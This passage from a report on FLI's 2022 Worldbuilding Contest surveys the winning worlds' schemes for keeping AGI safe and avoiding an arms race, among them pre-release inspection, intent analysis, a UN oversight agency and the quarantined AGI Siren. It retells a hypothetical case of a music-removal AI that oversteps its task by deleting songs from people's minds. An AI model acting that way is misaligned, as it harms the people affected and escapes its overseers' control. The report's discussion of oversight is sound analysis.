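| Not stated, probably third | *Digital Nations* | Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande |
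| Fourth | The Millennium Project's entry | The Millennium Project team |
| Fourth | Julian Dreiman's entry | Julian Dreiman |

FLI had planned one first prize, two second prizes and five third prizes, eight in all, so the featured entries are almost certainly the first three tiers. However, the notes list three entries in second place. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) confirms the second prize for *Core Central*, which it calls *Meraki*. Either FLI awarded an extra second prize, or the notes are wrong about *Peace Through Prophecy* or *Crossing Points*. If one of those two came third, and *Digital Nations* did too, the numbers match the plan. The five people behind *Crossing Points* would have shared $20,000 for a second prize and $4,000 for a third.

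Yass is the only person FLI credits with *To Light*, so the largest prize presumably earned no team bonus. On the same assumptions as before, this lowers the most FLI could have paid out from $140,000 to $120,000. The real figure was probably lower, since five of the eight featured worlds came from teams of three. Those eight teams had 3.5 members on average, compared with 2.4 in the contest as a whole. Larger teams may have had an advantage because the contest called for so many different skills, but the winner worked alone, and eight teams are too few to be sure.

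The ranking agreed well with the taste of at least one informed reader. Before the results came out, Wagner recommended four finalists as the most interesting to read. One was his own, and his descriptions of the others match *To Light*, *Core Central* and *Hall of Mirrors*. All four were among the eight. If he had picked the other three at random from the remaining 19 finalists, the chance of all three being among the eight would have been about 1 in 28. The two opinions may not have been independent, because the judges were receiving public feedback at the time and could have read his post.

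Wagner's descriptions also suggest that the judges did not simply reward the most sober forecast. He called *Core Central* professional and sensible, in contrast to the "wild sci-fi" of other entries, and recommended *To Light* to people who would rather have a superintelligent AI design an organism to live inside human bodies. The judges placed *To Light* first. In a comment under the post, the entry's author mentioned an appendix that examined its proposals more critically, which may have helped the entry.

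Much less is known about the fourth tier. The Millennium Project (2022) reported a fourth place for its team, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics said in a July update that Dreiman had come fourth out of 144 teams. FLI had planned ten fourth prizes below eight higher ones, so a fourth-place entry finished somewhere between ninth and eighteenth rather than fourth overall.

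## The winning worlds and what was done with them (2022 to 2026)

The winning entries contradict one another. In *Core Central*, one AGI serves the whole planet because two might fight. Julian Dreiman's fourth-placed entry has three AGIs, each built by a rival power. In *Hall of Mirrors*, hardly anyone has contact with an AGI. The two most useful contest questions for comparing these worlds are how AGI stayed safe and how people avoided an arms race.

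| World | AGI in 2045 | Ordinary life in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | A global alliance has built one, and it has merged into humanity. | A free pill prevents most diseases. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. |
| *Core Central* | A supercomputer under Antarctica directs a network of "Cores" around the world. | Friendly humanoid "Avatars" work as teachers, doctors and therapists. People need to work less and less. |
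| *Peace Through Prophecy* | Countries cooperate to develop a safe superintelligence. | Governments use new methods of voting and forecasting. People live in closer communities. |
| *Digital Nations* | "Digital people" grow up in human care. | People can belong to nations that have no territory. |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | One company keeps the only AGI in quarantine. | Most people live fairly well, in separate media bubbles. |
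| *Crossing Points* | A few huge, expensive systems serve governments and companies. | Robots do much of the manual work, and people have a basic income. |

### How AGI stayed safe

Mako Yass, who trained in programming and philosophy and lives in Auckland, entered mainly because others said that nobody could satisfy the rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about *To Light*, he said they had a point but their argument had gaps. Like the critics, he expected a fast takeoff. He thought it quite likely that AGI would already be far beyond human ability when it arrived, about four years after self-driving cars, and that people would get only one attempt at making it safe.

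His solution was to inspect AI systems before anyone released them. Researchers would find where a system stores its knowledge, look there for facts that any capable system must have, such as the colours of the sky and the sea, and use these to help decode the rest. They could then put questions to the system in its own internal format, and ideally it would answer them as truthfully as it answers its own questions. One example in Yass's appendix to the entry is whether anything like humans would still be walking around in an Earth-like environment in 100 years if the system had free access to the internet.

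An answer of "no" would be alarming, but Yass admitted that simple questions like this cannot distinguish a disaster from a change that people chose, such as moving their minds into sturdier bodies. He also wrote that the inspection is "not a reliable test for alignment" and corrected the entry where it had implied otherwise.

The seven-member Cambridge team behind *Core Central* wanted to use "intent analysis" to examine an AI's plans before it acted. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about their world, team member John Burden explained why with a story he had seen online. A company builds an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet, which sounds harmless, but the AI notices that people also carry songs in their heads and deletes those too. Intent analysis would have revealed the steps the AI planned to take, so that someone could have stopped it. Burden conceded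 that nobody yet knows how to do this.

In the team's timeline, several early scares with runaway AI push people to work on the problem, and funding for alignment rises enormously from the late 2020s. Once the Cores are running, a new United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, oversees them with about 10,000 human staff and parts of the AI system. According to CSER, its officers make sure that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures. Burden said that the agency can only keep an aligned system aligned, and that people must get the alignment right beforehand. If one Core went wrong, Core Central would probably remove it.

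The agency doesn't look very independent. An AI system founded it, and some of its officers are Avatars, which constantly take instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. A fault in Core Central itself could easily spread to the inspectors.

Other teams relied on limiting what AGI could do or who could use it. In *Digital Nations*, current AI methods stall, and people reach AGI by imitating the structure of the human brain. The resulting digital people need to be brought up, almost like children. They may also have a built-in aversion to improving themselves, or a fixed maximum speed of thought. The story depends heavily on such limits, because an AGI that matches humans at every task can also do AI research, and without them it could design a successor that nobody had brought up. The limits would fail if even one developer left them out.

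In *Crossing Points*, AGI is rare because it needs so much computing power, and a UN consortium regulates the few systems that exist. Vanessa Hanschke, a computer scientist on the team, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about it that people tend to picture AI as something that "lives in the cloud", although it runs in data centres that consume a lot of energy. The need for so much computing power may be a safeguard only until someone finds a method that requires less.

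The limits are tightest in *Hall of Mirrors*. DeepMind has the world's only AGI, called Siren, and screens everyone who works with it. Siren has written some music and a few books on carefully chosen topics, and even people who have only heard the music are monitored afterwards. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, devised most of this world. He said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the world that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. People in his story have contained AGI but haven't made it safe. He thought any good future with AGI needed such containment, unless humanity could somehow make thousands of years of philosophical progress in 20.

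Narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but cannot match people at all of them, changes Vassar's society instead. It could in theory replace every office worker, but most keep their jobs and spend their days on office politics. Nobody lets Siren do anything, which is probably the simplest answer to the forum critics who doubted that AGI could exist for five years without upsetting the great powers. For the same reason, readers can learn little from the entry about living with AGI.

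### How people avoided an arms race

Yass expected his inspections to be most useful in diplomacy. If researchers could show world leaders that an AI system itself predicted human extinction after its release, the case for the danger would no longer rest on abstract arguments. In *To Light*, findings like this lead to a global alliance that includes all the major powers and that every advanced AI laboratory has to join. The alliance then builds a safe AGI in secure virtual workspaces.

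Virtual reality helps hold the alliance together. By 2037, the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, through a headset the size of ordinary glasses. Researchers can meet outsiders as easily as their own colleagues, so organisations struggle to stay separate, and Yass wondered whether an arms race would be possible. More contact would make secrets harder to keep, but a government that sees a frightening test result may conclude that its rivals are close to a powerful weapon and speed up its own work.

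Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley thought governments would first have to become better at making decisions. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, named two methods that could help, both supported by AI research tools. Liquid democracy lets people vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust. Under futarchy, a government picks the policy with the best forecast from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The price of a contract serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

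Suppose a government wants fewer AI accidents and is considering requiring a licence to train large systems. Traders in one market forecast the number of serious accidents with the licence, and traders in another forecast the number without it. If the forecasts are four accidents with the licence and nine without it, the government introduces the licence and refunds all the bets in the second market.

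This could work well for ordinary policy, but it works much less well for the largest risk in the contest, human extinction caused by AI. Traders have no financial reason to bet on extinction, however likely they think it is, because they would not be alive to collect their winnings. Governments would have to ask about smaller accidents instead and hope that these gave a fair warning.

In the team's story, the reforms spread because countries that adopt them grow faster and their rivals copy them. Wagner added that passing one reform makes the next one easier. A more capable civilisation then recognises the danger of misaligned AI and agrees on a plan for building it safely. The team also thought that uncertainty might help, because if AI changes so quickly that no country knows whether it will win or lose, each has a reason to accept fair rules. The weak point is timing, since governments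 that get better at large projects also get better at building AGI, and might build it before they reach an agreement.

In *Core Central*, countries join a shared system because it raises living standards, and those outside it fall behind. By 2043, every government uses it. Burden explained that the team preferred a single AGI because two powerful systems with slightly different values could come into conflict, as countries do, with humanity caught in between. This explains why nobody builds a rival later, but it is less convincing about the years before, when the same benefits would have given every power a reason to build an AGI first. The timeline ends with the world about to vote on merging all countries into one, so the great powers still exist in 2045, as the ground rules required.

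The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics describes a very different arrangement in Dreiman's entry, where only China, Europe and the US have the money, computing power and political support to build an AGI. China's serves state planning, Europe's has the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights built into it, and a private American company runs the third mainly for profit. Dreiman considered the American one "the most realistic". This arrangement fits the ground rules more closely than *Core Central* does, but it is also close to the situation Burden feared, with three systems that have quite different aims.

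In the strangest proposal, from *Crossing Points*, an AGI places stockpiles and trade routes where they will reduce tension between countries, and governments start to fight over who controls it. The AGI then creates a virtual war zone where countries compete for shares that give them a say in its updates. The guests credited the idea to their teammate Nicol Ogston, a civil servant, and compared it to betting on sport. The game might satisfy a wish to compete, but a losing country that still has a real army may not accept the result.

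In *Hall of Mirrors*, an AGI race is unlikely even without negotiation, because so few people know that there is anything to win. Most people cannot tell narrow AI from AGI, so almost no one outside DeepMind pays for AGI research. AGI is also expensive and politically contentious, and few people know how to build it. One well-informed government could still start a race.

### Would people want to live there?

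Brightmoss, the life-extending pill in *To Light*, was designed by an AI and stays alive inside the body. Drones shaped like doves hand it out free. Yass chose the name to make a rather alien medicine sound friendly and to admit that it is a living thing. In one of his stories, some people who refuse it live in a retreat without screens and call it "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus. Yass regarded every death from such a refusal as a tragedy, but said that a good future had to let people make that choice.

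People disagreed about what "aspirational" meant. One reader, Theodore, called it absurd that this world had won, since, he said, humanity could not even support people's current lifespans. He wanted direct democracy, universal income and self-sufficient communities. Yass replied that it would have been dishonest to show such reforms as especially important in history.

*Core Central* requires collecting a great deal of personal data, and the team's timeline includes political leaks of it. Burden had assumed people could opt out. He also said that those who opted in would get more from the system, which would put some pressure on everyone else to join.

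*Hall of Mirrors* is even harder to recognise as a hopeful world. Its people have good AI therapists, cheap travel and plentiful energy, and life expectancy in China is well over 100. But Vassar thought that hundreds of millions of people would probably be trapped in pornographic virtual worlds, with AI effectively controlling their minds. Wagner had been surprised by how bleak many of the finalists' stories were, and this one is bleak too.

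### The authors' own doubts

Vassar was the only guest in his episode, so his teammates, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, may not share the doubts he expressed in it. He called it "extremely contrived" that AGI develops as fast as it does in *Hall of Mirrors* and that people still handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He expected AGI to come much later, and humanity to survive for that reason. He also thought the society in his story had a more than 70%, and perhaps more than 80%, chance of collapsing before it reached the state he described.

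The contest's rules partly explain this. Each world had to include AGI by 2040, which Vassar thought was too early, and still turn out well. He said he had tried to avoid assumptions with a probability below about 10%. But a few assumptions near that limit are very unlikely to all be true, so a writer can accept every step of a story and still find the whole contrived.

Yass was just as frank in his appendix, which has a section for errors and another for jokes that he felt he should declare. In the entry, delegates from around the world spend a week in relaxed discussion and agree on how to combine everyone's wishes into one set of goals for the AGI. Yass wrote that he laughed whenever he reread that line, but kept it because he would rather publish a hopeful prophecy than one of endless conflict. This is an important gap, because an AGI that does what humanity wants is of little use until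 people have settled what that is. He also said that his solution to the arms race was not guaranteed to work.

Lara Mani, who brought the Cambridge team together, thought a unified world was a nice goal but did not know how realistic it was. CSER quotes Burden saying that their world "isn't perfect" and still has many problems. These doubts don't count against the entries, since FLI had not asked for likely futures, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the ideas.

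### Scripts, podcasts and later contests

FLI's first follow-up was a scriptwriting contest. On 8 June 2022, Aguirre and his colleague Emilia Javorsky attended a panel called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", hosted by Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme that advises screenwriters. A few weeks later, Jones announced that the programme had opened a competition called Blue Sky, with the Writers Guild of America East and FLI as its partners. Writers had to submit the pilot episode of a new television series set in a plausible, positive future, and explain in the script how the world had got there. They were free to invent that future, so the contest drew more on FLI's method than on the winning worlds.

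The worlds got more direct attention in the 2023 podcast series *Imagine A World*, in which host Guillaume Riesen interviewed members of each of the eight winning teams. FLI promised the first two episodes for early September and released the episode on *To Light* on 26 September. In the trailer, FLI warned listeners that they might love some of the worlds and not want to live in others, and said that it was "not endorsing any one idea". It repeated this disclaimer in the episodes.

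Riesen introduces *Crossing Points* as a third-place winner, so the extra second place in the series' notes was probably a mistake.

In 2024, FLI ran another creative contest, Superintelligence Imagined, this time asking for material about the risks of superintelligence. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, has held its own worldbuilding challenge, also set in 2045, and began a successor in 2026.

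### How far FLI met its goals

FLI wanted the contest to produce more positive thinking about the future, policy ideas, new collaborators and better messages. The evidence is strongest for the first, at least among the entrants. Mani said some of her team, who study catastrophic risks for a living, had hardly ever tried to think optimistically about the future, and held back for much of the process before they relaxed into it. Yass said he could see no solution to the geopolitical problem before the contest, and that the exercise led him to one possible answer. Vassar said the work had made some of his thinking more concrete, but his basic view of where the world was heading had been fairly stable for years. All three were prizewinners talking to FLI, which had awarded the prizes, so they were likely to be kinder about the contest than the average entrant.

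There is less to say about policy, though the entries contain proposals that someone could investigate, such as inspections before release or an international agency for alignment. Mani said that governments often don't adopt experts' recommendations, as happened with the long lists produced by many pandemic preparedness exercises before COVID. She was working on that problem herself. The podcast is also poor evidence of FLI's policy views, because its disclaimer said that FLI was presenting the ideas without supporting any of them.

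The contest clearly brought people together, though the best examples are of entrants meeting each other. Vassar found Franklin through a call for collaborators when the contest began. Mani worked with AI researchers in her own building who would not normally have been her collaborators. FLI had also hoped to reach people outside its existing circles, and the results were mixed. Burden, Mani and Vassar came from organisations that study extreme risks, and Wagner was active on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the winners also included a civil servant, researchers who study how people use computers, and, according to FLI, a startup adviser in Nairobi. The Blue Sky contest gave FLI the television partners it had wanted, but the panel and the partnership may have come about without the Worldbuilding Contest.

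FLI put its theory of messaging into practice. Riesen told listeners that communication about risk is most powerful when it comes with hope, and Mani, who researches the subject, agreed that the two belong together. It would take a survey or an experiment to show whether the worlds changed anyone's attitude to AI. The podcast audience may have been small. Zencastr, a podcast site, showed between 31 and 211 plays for five of the episodes, with the most for FLI's interview about *Digital Nations*. These counts probably miss most listeners, who use other apps.

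FLI's emphasis has also moved towards control of AI. In the July to September 2026 issues of the newsletter where Jones had announced the winners, FLI promoted a hub on global governance, an AI Safety Index and a hub on AI litigation. Three issues are too few to conclude that FLI has lost interest in hopeful futures, and it had always described reducing risk as half of its mission.
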